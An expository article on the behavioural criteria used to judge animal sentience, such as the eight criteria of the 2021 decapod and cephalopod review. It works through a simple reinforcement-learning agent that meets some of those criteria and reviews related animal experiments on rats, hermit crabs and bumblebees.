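# Minimal agents that satisfy behavioural criteria for sentience

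## Sentience and the behavioural criteria used for animals

Sentience is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure, hunger or comfort. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, and a crab cannot describe its own. Researchers who want to know whether crabs, octopuses or bees are sentient therefore study their nervous systems and, to a large extent, their behaviour, such as whether an animal tolerates an electric shock to keep something it wants, or avoids a place where it was hurt. A computer program of a few lines can also weigh a harm against a reward and learn to avoid a harmful location, but few people would suppose that it feels anything. A minimal agent is a system like this, which has very little machinery but produces a behaviour on a list of criteria for sentience. Whether such agents discredit the criteria depends on what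 the criteria are and what they were meant to do.

### Feeling, detecting and thinking

*Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the word "sentience". Broadly, it means the capacity for any subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the animal. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Narrowly, it means the capacity for experiences with valence, which are good or bad for the one who has them. The narrow sense matters most in ethics and animal welfare law, and is the one used from here on. A creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient, if it consciously saw colours and shapes but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant.

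Sentience is also distinct from intelligence. An animal can be in pain without being able to reflect on its pain or recognise pain in others. Jeremy Bentham relied on this distinction when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Conversely, skill at solving problems does not by itself show that the solver feels anything.

The distinction between sentience and nociception causes most of the trouble. Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli, such as extreme heat, acid or a cut, together with the response to them. In animals it begins with specialised receptors called nociceptors, and it may or may not involve felt pain. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex starts pulling the hand back before the pain arrives, so the pain cannot have caused the withdrawal. Pain in humans has a sensory side (something is wrong with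 my finger) and an affective side (it is horrible), and the affective side is what matters for welfare. An animal that flinches from a hot surface shows nociception, but the flinch alone does not show that the animal felt anything horrible.

### Why researchers use lists

The best evidence that other people are sentient is that they talk about their feelings. Animals can't do this, so researchers need other evidence, and for mammals they usually start with the brain. Other mammals have the same six-layered neocortex as humans, the outer brain tissue most closely linked to conscious experience in humans. Birds lack a neocortex but have a structure with similar patterns of connection. Comparing brains is less useful for fish, whose brains contain nothing closely resembling a neocortex, and almost no use for invertebrates, which have been evolving separately from humans for over 500 million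 years.

A brain unlike ours does not rule out sentience. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, point out that octopuses can see even though their eyes are built very differently from those of mammals. Sentience might also be possible in brains built in different ways. Speech, too, is less essential as evidence of sentience than it may seem. In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025), a dialogue between three positions, the moderate speaker notes that nobody waits for a baby to talk before crediting it with joy or distress, since conscious feeling is the best explanation of how the baby behaves.

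Behaviour is hard to interpret as evidence of sentience. Browning and Birch repeat an example from the philosopher Matthias Michel, in which a paramecium, a single-celled organism, backs away from a strong salt solution and swims off in another direction. Almost nobody infers that it is in pain, and the obvious reason is that it has no nervous system. But a sceptic about fish pain can similarly point out that fish have no neocortex, and it is hard to explain why lacking a nervous system should block the inference when lacking a neocortex should not. Browning and Birch think that the current understanding of consciousness is too immature to explain this without controversial assumptions.

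In practice, researchers collect markers, which are observable features that they take to raise the probability that an animal is sentient, without proving it. A marker that is a behaviour is called a behavioural criterion. In a 1991 report edited by Jane Smith and Kenneth Boyd, a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics produced an influential list of seven markers. It included receptors for opioids, a response to injury "functionally similar" to the human one, and an unwillingness to go through a painful procedure again.

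Birch and colleagues found this list too narrow in one way and too lax in another. It was too narrow because opioids might not be the chemicals that dampen pain in an invertebrate. It was too lax because a "functionally similar" response could be a mere reflex, and because an animal might shy away from a repeated procedure only through sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after stimulation. Sensitisation occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, and the reviewers assumed that a criterion such animals can meet would persuade few scientists. The objection that something too simple passes the test therefore helped to shape the present list, and did not originate with programmers.

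### The eight criteria

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) commissioned the 2021 review from the consulting arm of the London School of Economics. The reviewers drew on more than 300 scientific studies and assessed two groups of animals: cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Their eight criteria, slightly condensed, are these:

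1. Nociceptors. The animal has receptors sensitive to noxious stimuli.
2. Integrative brain regions. It has parts of the brain that can combine information from different senses.
3. Connections between them. Nerve pathways run from the nociceptors to the integrative regions.
4. Effects of drugs or natural painkillers. Chemicals acting on the nervous system change how the animal responds to a noxious stimulus, in a way that fits the idea that they relieve pain or distress. The chemicals may be the animal's own neurotransmitters, or they may be anaesthetics, painkillers, or drugs against anxiety or depression.
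5. Motivational trade-offs. The animal weighs the badness of a noxious or threatening stimulus against the value of a possible reward, and its decisions are flexible enough to indicate "centralized, integrative processing of information involving an evaluative common currency".
6. Flexible self-protection. It tends, guards, grooms or rubs a wound in a way that probably requires it to represent where on its body the harm is.
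7. Associative learning. It comes to associate noxious stimuli with neutral ones, or it learns new ways of avoiding noxious stimuli through reinforcement. Sensitisation does not count, and neither does habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus.
8. Valuing pain relief. When injured, it learns to give itself a painkiller or anaesthetic, or learns to prefer a location where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of other needs such as food.

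The same team published the list again in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022). The wording is nearly the same, but refers to a "common measure of value" instead of a common currency.

The reviewers divide the list in half, into neurobiological criteria and cognitive or behavioural ones. Dividing the neurobiological half further helps here. Three of its criteria are anatomical (nociceptors, integrative regions and the pathways between them), and one is pharmacological (the effect of drugs on responses to harm). The other four criteria are behavioural (trade-offs, self-protection, associative learning and the valuing of pain relief), although testing the last one also requires a drug.

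A program has no anatomy or neurotransmitters, so it can meet the anatomical criteria only by analogy. One can label an input "damage" and call it a nociceptor, or add a variable that shrinks the damage signal and call it morphine. But software can literally meet some of the behavioural criteria. A program that finds out by trial and error how to avoid a harmful location has learned to avoid it, rather than merely simulating learning. A program's choices can also literally shift with the size of a reward and the severity of a harm. Other behavioural criteria are harder to apply to software, because wound-tending requires a body with distinct locations, and a preference for pain relief requires something that could count as pain relief. Minimal agents therefore challenge the behavioural criteria, especially trade-offs and learning, but not the anatomical ones.

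Judgements about the animals in dispute depend mostly on the behavioural criteria, because comparisons of brain structure give so little guidance there. Birch and colleagues say that valuing pain relief is particularly compelling evidence in its own right, whereas a non-sentient animal could easily have nociceptors. The trade-off criterion names a behaviour, but it is on the list because the reviewers think the behaviour indicates a kind of processing in which one centre combines information and compares values. The inference therefore goes from the behaviour to the processing and then from the processing to feeling, and a minimal agent could cast doubt on either step.

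### Grades of evidence and their effect on the law

The reviewers gave each group of animals a confidence level for each criterion, from "very high" down to "no confidence", based on the amount and quality of the evidence. They then counted the criteria that each group met with high or very high confidence.

| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade | Examples from the 2021 review |
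|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience | Octopuses |
| 5–6 | Strong evidence | True crabs |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence | Squid, cuttlefish, crayfish, hermit crabs and their relatives |
| 2 | Some evidence | Spiny lobsters |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely | Nautiluses, penaeid shrimps |

Low confidence in this scheme means only that the evidence is thin. The reviewers were never confident that a group failed a criterion, which they attribute partly to having been asked to look at plausible candidates. For comparison, they note that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

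The review quickly affected legislation. It came out on 19 November 2021, while a bill on animal sentience was going through Parliament. According to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the House of Lords then amended the bill to include both groups, at a stage the bill reached on 6 December. The Act covers all vertebrates other than humans, all cephalopods and all decapods. It sets up a committee to report on whether the government has paid proper regard to the welfare of these animals in its policies, but it does not prohibit any treatment of them. Ministers must respond to each report within three months.

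The reviewers had also asked for protection under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the law against cruelty and neglect, but that has not happened. The Animal Sentience Committee complained about the gap in January 2026 in *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*. In November, Veit (2026) published an open letter in *Breaking News* in which 126 academics and professionals asked ministers to close the gap and to set up a regular procedure for deciding when new evidence justifies including more animals.

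*Six-legged suffering* (Ireland, 2025) reports that a group including Jonathan Birch applied the eight criteria to insects in 2022 and found that flies, cockroaches and their close relatives met six. Several crustaceans already covered by the Act met fewer. Ireland also reports the standard sceptical reply that someone could program a robot to do what insects do and nobody would think it conscious. If that reply is sound, it also applies to other animals judged by their behaviour.

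### What a marker is supposed to do

The eight criteria are meant to shift the probability of sentience, some by a lot and some by very little, rather than prove it. Birch and colleagues write that none is a "smoking gun", and that any set of signs could conceivably occur without sentience. Crump and colleagues say that nociceptors raise the probability of pain only "slightly", much as having eyes raises the probability of conscious vision. They also concede that rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, which are presumably not sentient, can do simple associative learning and make simple trade-offs. They keep the criteria, but conclude that researchers need to find out which forms of learning and trade-off sentience helps with.

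Because the list treats behaviours as evidence of sentience, it is harder to refute than a definition would be. One non-sentient system with a listed behaviour would disprove the claim that every system with that behaviour is sentient, but the behaviour could still make sentience more likely, just as a smoke detector can be useful despite one false alarm. However, a behaviour found in every system would provide no evidence of sentience. Anyone who defends the list this way therefore has to say how many false positives are too many, and whether a false positive from a program has any bearing on a positive result from a crab.

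*Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), the team's reply to its critics, comes closest to an answer. Some critics had objected that the criteria are linked to sentience only in humans and might have no link to it in other animals. The team grants that for any single ability that humans exercise only consciously, an unconscious animal might plausibly have evolved another way of doing it. But it argues that a whole set of such abilities is less likely to arise without sentience as the lines of evidence multiply. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the combination of abilities, so it is weaker where one simple mechanism could produce several of them. The team accepts that its criteria are not fully independent.

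A dispute about the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons, shows how much the scheme leaves to judgement. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued that the worm meets three criteria, enough for "substantial evidence" of sentience, and counted this against the scheme. Kristin Andrews, also a philosopher, took the worm's success on some of the criteria as a sign that it may be sentient. Crump and colleagues replied that the grades are a rule of thumb, that anyone may depart from them for a stated reason, and that the worm's failure on other criteria, which Irvine cited, is a possible reason. Similarly, a program that made trade-offs and learned to avoid harm would meet two criteria, enough for "some evidence" if the criteria are simply counted. Anyone who finds that absurd can point to the program's lack of a nervous system, but would then have to explain why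 a nervous system matters so much.

The list is also provisional. It replaced an earlier one and is open to amendment as new indicators or better theories appear. Birch has since moved away from asking for a verdict on sentience. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) proposes that decision-makers instead ask whether a system is a "sentience candidate", for which it would be negligent not to consider precautions. That eases the practical problem, but someone still has to decide which evidence makes a system a candidate.

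### How a program learns to avoid harm

The simplest way to build a minimal agent is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from a numerical reward signal. At every step the program is in some state, which may be just a label for its location, and it chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is positive for something that stands in for food and negative for something that stands in for a shock. For each action in each state, the program stores a value, which is an estimate of how much reward tends to follow. After each step it adjusts the estimate slightly towards what happened. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest stored value, but occasionally it tries another in case the estimate is wrong. After enough repetitions it heads for the food and avoids the shock. It continues to avoid the place where the shock was for a while after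 the shock has been switched off, because the stored value stays low until new visits correct it. The word "reward" comes from psychology, but here it refers to a number, and using the word does not show that the program feels pleasure.

An animal can meet the criterion for associative learning by learning through reinforcement to avoid a noxious stimulus. The minimal agent's behaviour closely matches this. If a trivial program shows the listed behaviour, it is unclear what that behaviour is evidence of in animals.

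## A worked agent that stores six numbers

A program that keeps one value for each action can learn to avoid harm. With slightly more storage, it can also accept more harm when it is hungrier and, only while injured, prefer a place that relieves the injury. All of this takes only six stored numbers, two body signals and two formulas. The agent described here is an illustration that anyone can check with a calculator, not a published experiment, but most of its parts come from published models of how animals and people learn.

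### The parts and the two formulas

The agent repeatedly chooses between two places, L and R. For each place it stores three numbers, which all start at zero:

- F, the food it has learned to expect there
- N, the harm it has learned to expect there
- A, the relief it has learned to expect there, measured as the share of its injury signal that a visit removes (0 for none, 1 for all)

Two further numbers, hunger h and injury j, describe the state of its body at the moment of choice. The experimenter sets these, so the agent does not have to learn them. The value of a place is

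U = hF − N + jA

Food therefore counts for more when the agent is hungry and relief counts for more when it is injured, while harm always counts in full.

After a visit, each stored number for that place moves halfway to the value the agent met there. If N was 2 and the visit brings a harm of 4, N becomes 3. The numbers for the other place don't change. A, the number for relief, changes only on visits the agent makes while injured, because otherwise there is no injury signal to remove.

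The agent then chooses L with probability

P(L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(L) − U(R))))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two places have equal values, the agent picks L half the time. If L is better by 1, it picks L 73% of the time, and if L is better by 4, 98% of the time. The probability never quite reaches 0 or 100%.

Both formulas are standard and appear in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019). The paper's learning rule, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, is Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where Q is the stored value, r is the outcome, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The agent's half-way rule is the case α = ½. The paper's choice rule, softmax, multiplies the values by a setting, β, before comparing them. With two options and β = 1, it reduces to the agent's formula above. At β = 0 the choice is random,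 and at very high β the agent always picks the option with the higher value. Setting β to 2 would turn the 73% into 88%, so the exact percentages in what follows mean little, but they would move in the same directions for any β above zero.

Scientists also use the learning rule to model learning about harm. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* explains the rule to animal welfare researchers with the example of a rat learning that a light above a trough means sugar solution. *Tonic pain modulates neural correlates of associative phasic pain memories* applies it to people learning which cues come before pain. That study enters each trial into the formula as 1 if the person received pain and 0 if not.

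### Avoiding a place after the harm has gone

If L contains a harm of 4 and R contains nothing, three visits to L raise N from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Once the harm is removed, the two places are identical, but the agent still values L at −3.5 and R at 0, so it chooses L about 3% of the time. This is conditioned place avoidance, in which an agent stays away from a place where it was harmed, even after the harm is gone.

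A reflex could not produce this result, because the stimulus that would trigger one is absent. Sensitisation could not produce it either, because a more reactive agent would be warier of both places, whereas this one has a stored harm for L and none for R.

The avoidance also lasts, because only new visits to L can correct N. At 3% per choice, the agent takes about 34 choices on average to go back once. That visit halves N to 1.75, which raises the chance of choosing L to 15%, and a further visit raises it to 29%. An experimenter could end the avoidance much faster by putting the agent in L. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, simulate a similar problem in human patients. Someone whose back has healed may avoid the movements that would show it has healed, and so keep believing it is injured.

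### Weighing food against harm

In the trade-off test, L holds 6 units of food and R holds 1, and the agent has visited both often enough for its stored numbers to settle at the true amounts. Hunger is set to 1. With a harm of 4 in L, L is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and R is worth 1, so the agent chooses L 73% of the time. With a harm of 6, L is worth 0 and the agent chooses it only 27% of the time, so it usually gives up the better food when the harm is large enough. If hunger doubles and the harm stays at 6, L is worth 12 − 6 = 6 and R is worth 2, so the agent chooses L 98% of the time.

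All three results follow from the difference in value between the places, which is 5h − N. The agent is indifferent when the harm equals five times its hunger, which is 5 units at h = 1 and 10 units at h = 2. Its choices shift gradually with food, harm and hunger together, whereas a fixed rule such as "leave if the harm exceeds 5" would produce a sudden switch at the same level of harm regardless of hunger. In this limited sense, U is the common currency that Birch and colleagues took trade-offs to indicate.

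A change in hunger affects the agent's next choice without any relearning, even if the agent has never been that hungry before. Animals can do something similar, but ordinary learning models have trouble reproducing it. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) point out that a model with a single stored value can change it only gradually, through new experience. An animal's attraction to a cue for salt, however, can rise as soon as its body runs short of salt, before it has tasted salt in that condition. Their model therefore multiplies the learned reward by a factor for the body's state. The factor is 1 if the state has not changed since learning, lower if the animal is sated and higher if it has an appetite.

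Hunger plays the same part in the six-number agent and has the same limitation, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn something bad into something good. Animals do show such reversals. For example, a very salty taste repels a normal animal but attracts a salt-starved one. Zhang and colleagues handle these cases with a second version of their model, which adds a term instead of multiplying, but the six-number agent has no equivalent.

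The closest published relative of the agent's value formula comes from van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, who derive theirs from the needs of the body. Suppose an animal has a current level S of some nutrient and a desired level S\*. They assume that its condition gets worse with the square of the gap, so that the desirability of a state is −½(S − S\*)². Call the shortfall m = S\* − S. A meal of size r then changes the desirability by

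mr − r²/2

The first term is a benefit that grows with hunger. The second is a penalty for the danger of overshooting, and it doesn't depend on hunger. A meal of 2 is worth 6 − 2 = 4 when the shortfall is 3, and −2 when there is no shortfall.

In their model, the brain also learns the two terms in separate stores. One group of neurons promotes an action and another inhibits it, and dopamine shifts the balance towards the first group when the animal is hungry. The six-number agent likewise stores food and harm separately and multiplies only the food value by hunger. The harm in their model comes mainly from eating too much, whereas the agent's is more like a shock, though van Swieten and Bogacz suggest that the inhibiting neurons may also encode drawbacks such as effort. *Stimulating human prefrontal cortex increases reward learning* also uses separate stores in its model of human choice,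 which gives each person one running estimate for wins and another for losses and feeds the difference into the same kind of choice formula.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) give a principled reason for making reward depend on the body. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, they define a primary reward as an outcome that meets a physiological need, and prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

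The agent's formula would nevertheless be dangerous for a living thing, because it only adds and subtracts, so enough food outweighs any harm, even a fatal one. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that a living thing's needs cannot be added up like this. An animal in a burning building that is 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated does not have a "total need" of 16/20, because cooling down would not stop it suffocating. They accept that an agent must finally compare its options on a single scale, but they want the comparison to ensure that each need is met in its own right. The six-number agent has no such safeguard, but it still makes trade-offs, and arguably rather pure ones, because its formula measures everything in the same unit.

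### Seeking relief

The next test removes the food and the harm and sets the injury signal to 4. R does nothing. L removes the whole injury signal, as a fast painkiller might, but only for the length of a visit. Three visits to L take A from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The next time the injury signal is 4, L is worth 4 × 0.875 = 3.5 and the agent chooses it 97% of the time. The agent chooses L 71% of the time with a mild injury of 1, and 50% of the time with no injury, when L is worth nothing.

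Animals that preferred such a place only while injured would meet the criterion of valuing pain relief, and the agent produces the same pattern with one multiplication. But this result is less secure than the other two, because a critic could deny that a fall in a variable labelled "injury" is pain relief.

The agent also has an easier task than an animal, because it receives an exact reading of its injury. In the model by Mahajan and colleagues, by contrast, an agent is either healthy or injured and does not know which. Its belief is the probability it assigns to being injured, and it can do something demanding, rest, or probe for injury. Demanding activity scores +100 if the agent is healthy and −400 if it is injured, while rest scores −100 if it is healthy and +100 if it is injured. If it had to choose between activity and rest immediately, it should rest whenever it put the chance of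 injury above about 29%. When it starts from 50%, it instead probes repeatedly, with a small penalty each time if it is injured, until it is sure enough to choose one. Mahajan and colleagues equate the belief with lasting pain, which they call a substantial simplification.

*The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* (Zhang, Mano and colleagues, 2018) likewise treats relief from lasting pain in humans as a case of reinforcement learning.

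### Removing the parts one at a time

Taking the agent apart shows which piece of machinery each test depends on. In the table, every percentage is the chance of choosing L.

| Part removed | Harm in L now off | Harm in L rises from 4 to 6 | Hunger doubles at harm 6 | L gave relief earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Avoids L (3%) | Gives way (73% to 27%) | Returns (27% to 98%) | Prefers L only if injured (97%, against 50%) |
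| Learning | No avoidance (50%) | Gives way (73% to 27%) | Returns (27% to 98%) | No preference once the painkiller has gone (50%) |
| Separate food and harm stores | Avoids L (3%) | Gives way (73% to 27%) | Moves the wrong way (27% to 12%) | Prefers L only if injured (97%, against 50%) |
| Hunger | Avoids L (3%) | Gives way (73% to 27%) | No change (27%) | Prefers L only if injured (97%, against 50%) |
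| Injury signal | Avoids L (3%) | Gives way (73% to 27%) | Returns (27% to 98%) | Same preference always (71%) |

With learning removed, the agent reads what is in each place now instead of consulting a memory. It still makes the same trade-offs, because they depend only on the present food and harm, but it stops avoiding a place once the harm there is gone. Place avoidance therefore needs a memory, while a trade-off needs only a way to compare food and harm, so an animal that shows one behaviour may lack the mechanism for the other.

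Merging the food and harm stores gives each place one number for food minus harm, learned at a hunger of 1. L, with 6 units of food and 6 of harm, has a stored value of 0, and R has a stored value of 1. At a constant hunger, the merged agent behaves exactly like the original. If hunger doubles and multiplies the stored numbers, they become 0 and 2, which makes the hungrier agent less willing to go to L, where the food is. If hunger doesn't multiply the merged numbers, the agent's chance of choosing L stays at 27% until it learns from new visits what the places are worth at the higher hunger. One new visit to each place would raise that chance to 82%.

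An experimenter who varied only the reward and the harm therefore could not tell one store from two, but changing the animal's hunger just before it chooses could distinguish them. The merged agent also shows that, without the relief test, two numbers instead of six, one for each place, are enough for learned avoidance and for a trade-off at constant hunger.

A larger published simulation also shows the importance of memory. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) describes an agent that divides its working time among activities and stores two numbers for each, an estimate of its yield and an estimate of the discomfort it causes. The agent looks for the highest-yielding mix of work that keeps total discomfort under a ceiling, rather than subtracting discomfort from yield. In a simulation of 2,000 floor layers' knees, this agent extended working life from age 55.2 to 59.6. An agent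 with the same damage signal but no memory beyond the current day gained only about one year. The signal is present only during the harmful work, so this second agent returns to that work whenever the signal fades.

Memory does not always help. In the same paper, a simulated care robot served 323 months with the damage signal and 51 without it, but remembering the signal shortened its service by 34 months. Maass calls the stored trace "deliberately almost nothing" and says that "nothing affective is implemented".

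### Learning from warnings

The six-number agent learns only about what it meets in a place, so it cannot learn that a light predicts a shock. Animals learn such warnings readily. *Safety out of control* describes the typical experiment, in which a tone predicts a shock unless the animal moves to another compartment or presses a lever in time. Early learning theorists found the animals' success puzzling because it was hard to see how the absence of a shock could reward the action that prevented it.

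Temporal-difference learning offers a solution. The idea is to correct a prediction using the next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the error that drives the learning as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the predicted value of the current situation, V(s′) is the predicted value of the next one, and r is the reward on the way between them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step V(s) changes by α times δ. For the agent's store of harm, with the same half-way learning as before, the update is

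N(s) ← N(s) + ½[n + γN(s′) − N(s)]

where n is the harm that the agent meets before it reaches the next situation. If γ is 0 this is simply the old rule.

In this example, a light always comes on one step before the agent enters a place with a shock of 4, and γ is 1. On the first run the agent gets the shock, and the stored harm for the place rises to 2. The stored harm for the light stays at 0, because the place still had a stored harm of 0 when the agent moved on from the light. On the second run the light moves halfway towards the place's 2, reaching 1, and the place rises to 3. The light reaches 2 after the third run and 2.75 after the fourth. If the agent can now step aside to a safe place when the light comes on, it stays only about 6% of the time, although the light itself has never harmed it.

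The predictions also solve the puzzle of how the agent can learn when nothing happens. When it steps from the light to safety, the predicted harm falls from 2.75 to 0. In the original formula, where harm counts as negative reward, this is an error of +2.75, which affects learning in the same way as an unexpected reward. In a longer chain of events, the agent learns to predict harm from earlier and earlier warnings.

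*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a fuller version. A light starts each trial, a shock follows some steps later, and the agent can jump over a barrier for a small penalty. The agent first learns negative values for the moments before the shock, and only then learns to jump. After the shock is turned off, the agent keeps jumping for many trials before it stops, as rodents do in the same situation.

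The temporal-difference error has a counterpart in the brain, which is one reason researchers take the comparison with animals seriously. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward, but after training they respond to the cue that predicts it and hardly at all to the reward itself. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which animals learned that a cue predicted salt while they were short of it. When these animals were no longer short of salt, their dopamine neurons responded neither to the cue nor to the salt. The simple formula doesn't include the animal's needs, so it predicts the same response whether or not the animal is short of salt. Multiplying both the actual and the expected reward by the animal's current need reproduces the main pattern, much as hunger multiplies food in the six-number agent.

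### Earlier learning machines and simulated animals

Machines of this kind are about as old as the computer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to a 1948 report by Alan Turing, who sketched a "pleasure-pain system". Where the machine had no instruction, it would act at random and make a tentative note of what it did. A pain signal would cancel these notes, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Claude Shannon built a mechanical mouse, Theseus, that learned its way through a maze. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, described in 1959, moved its score for a position closer to the scores of positions later in the game. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference algorithms of the 1980s turned out to be a refinement of that method.

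The physiologist William Grey Walter came closer to the animal experiments with the wheeled robots, called tortoises, that he built around 1950. According to Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, each had in effect two neurones. A tortoise approached moderate light, turned away from strong light and backed off from obstacles. Its needs also affected its choices, since a brightly lit hutch repelled it when its batteries were full and attracted it when they were low.

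Grey Walter added learning with a circuit named CORA, which the Science Museum Group dates to about 1953. Boden explains that a tortoise with CORA and a microphone would learn to retreat at the sound of a whistle if the whistle had often come just before the tortoise hit an obstacle. By Grey Walter's account, the training consisted of about a dozen rounds of blowing a police whistle and kicking the machine. A few valves and relays could therefore learn to avoid a warning signal some four decades before the Institute of Medical Ethics listed its markers for animal pain.

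Later simulated animals had several needs at once. In *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, Gershenson and González gave theirs hunger, thirst and fatigue, and a virtual world with food, water, obstacles and blobs to run away from. They studied how to combine a need with what the animal perceives. If the two are added, a strong enough stimulus can make a full animal eat. If they are multiplied, a starving animal with no food in view doesn't search for any. Gershenson and González multiplied the need by the sum of the stimulus and an adjustable constant, so the animal keeps some drive to search even when it sees nothing. The constant changed with experience. In two very hungry animals that started with the same value, it rose to its maximum in the one whose world had no food and fell in the one that found plenty. The six-number agent only multiplies,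 so hunger alone would not make it search. If it has found no food in either place, it chooses between them at random even when extremely hungry.

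## Motivational trade-offs

A motivational trade-off is a choice that varies with both the size of a reward and the severity of a harm, as if the animal had weighed one against the other. The six-number agent makes such choices by adding and subtracting. Rats, crabs and bees also make them. So does a worm whose nervous system is simple enough for biologists to trace the choice from neuron to neuron, and this worm is the strongest challenge to the view that trade-offs are evidence of feeling.

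### Which trade-offs count

Biologists use the word "trade-off" for many things that involve no choice. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, mention chickadees, small North American birds whose populations in harsher climates seem to have evolved better spatial memory but less mental flexibility. This trade-off arose through natural selection, without any individual bird choosing it. Zebra finches adjust within their own lifetimes, but also without choosing. The parents' calls signal the nest temperature to the unhatched chicks, which then grow and beg in a way that suits it.

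Parasitoid wasps come closer to making a choice. They lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, and a wasp must eventually leave one patch of hosts to look for a better one. In some species, the wasp seems to follow a built-in rule rather than feel a growing urge to move on. It leaves with a probability that depends on how many hosts it has met in the patch. On average, this rule comes close to the best balance between staying and leaving in the species' usual surroundings, although the wasp need not represent what it would gain or lose by either.

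Brown and Birch call a trade-off motivational only if the animal represents its options and balances them at the time of choosing. This is stricter than the definition at the head of this section, which only requires the animal to behave "as if" it had weighed something. Behaviour can show that a choice is graded and sensible, but a good enough fixed rule would produce the same behaviour except in circumstances that the rule did not fit.

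### Rats, hermit crabs and bees

In the 1980s and 1990s the physiologist Michel Cabanac and colleagues studied trade-offs in rats. When rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food, they ate larger meals and made fewer trips. In a later experiment, Balasko and Cabanac let thirsty rats drink as much as they wanted at the end of a tunnel, and varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank a little more with each small rise in warmth or sweetness. The results formed a smooth surface that predicted how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Much earlier studies of electric shock and eating had instead found an abrupt cut-off, which a simple switch could produce.

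Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some species of shell to others. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (Elwood, 2021) reviews experiments in which crabs received small electric shocks inside their shells. They abandoned less preferred shells at a lower voltage than preferred ones, and at a fixed voltage they were more likely to abandon the less preferred kind. They were less likely to leave if the water smelled of a predator. When the experimenters offered an empty shell up to a day after the shocks, shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked crabs, inspected its interior less thoroughly and were more likely to move in.

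Elwood defines a reflex as a short-term reaction that takes no account of the animal's other needs, so these responses are not reflexes in his sense. That definition is open to dispute, since Charles Sherrington found flexible, well-coordinated reflexes in mammals whose spinal cords had no connection to the brain, as Zalucki, Brown and Key point out in *What if worms were sentient?* (2023). Flexibility alone therefore does not show that a brain was involved. However, the crab's choice depends on the shock, the quality of the shell and a smell in the water, and information from such different senses probably meets only in central parts of the nervous system.

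The bumblebee experiment went further by making the bees choose from memory. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bees into an arena one at a time. The arena had four feeders, two of one colour and two of another. One colour always marked the high-quality feeders, which held a 40% sugar solution. The other marked feeders that held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each bee made five to ten trips with every feeder at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, it made more trips with the two high-quality feeders on pads heated to 55°C.

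When both colours offered 40% sugar, the bees took half their feeds from the high-quality feeders before these were heated and 30% afterwards. They fed more from the hot feeders when the unheated ones offered weaker sugar water. They also learned to choose with less checking, as the average number of times a bee landed on a feeder and left without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last. Bees cannot detect the strength of unscented sugar water without tasting it, so they were probably going by colour or position.

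In a follow-up experiment, the same team trained ten bees with 40% sugar in the high-quality feeders and either 10% or 40% in the others, then tested them with unheated feeders that held only water. *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* reports that bees trained with equal sugar still avoided the colour that had been hot, while bees trained with the 10% alternative still preferred it. These choices did not differ significantly from the ones in training, but with so few bees, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

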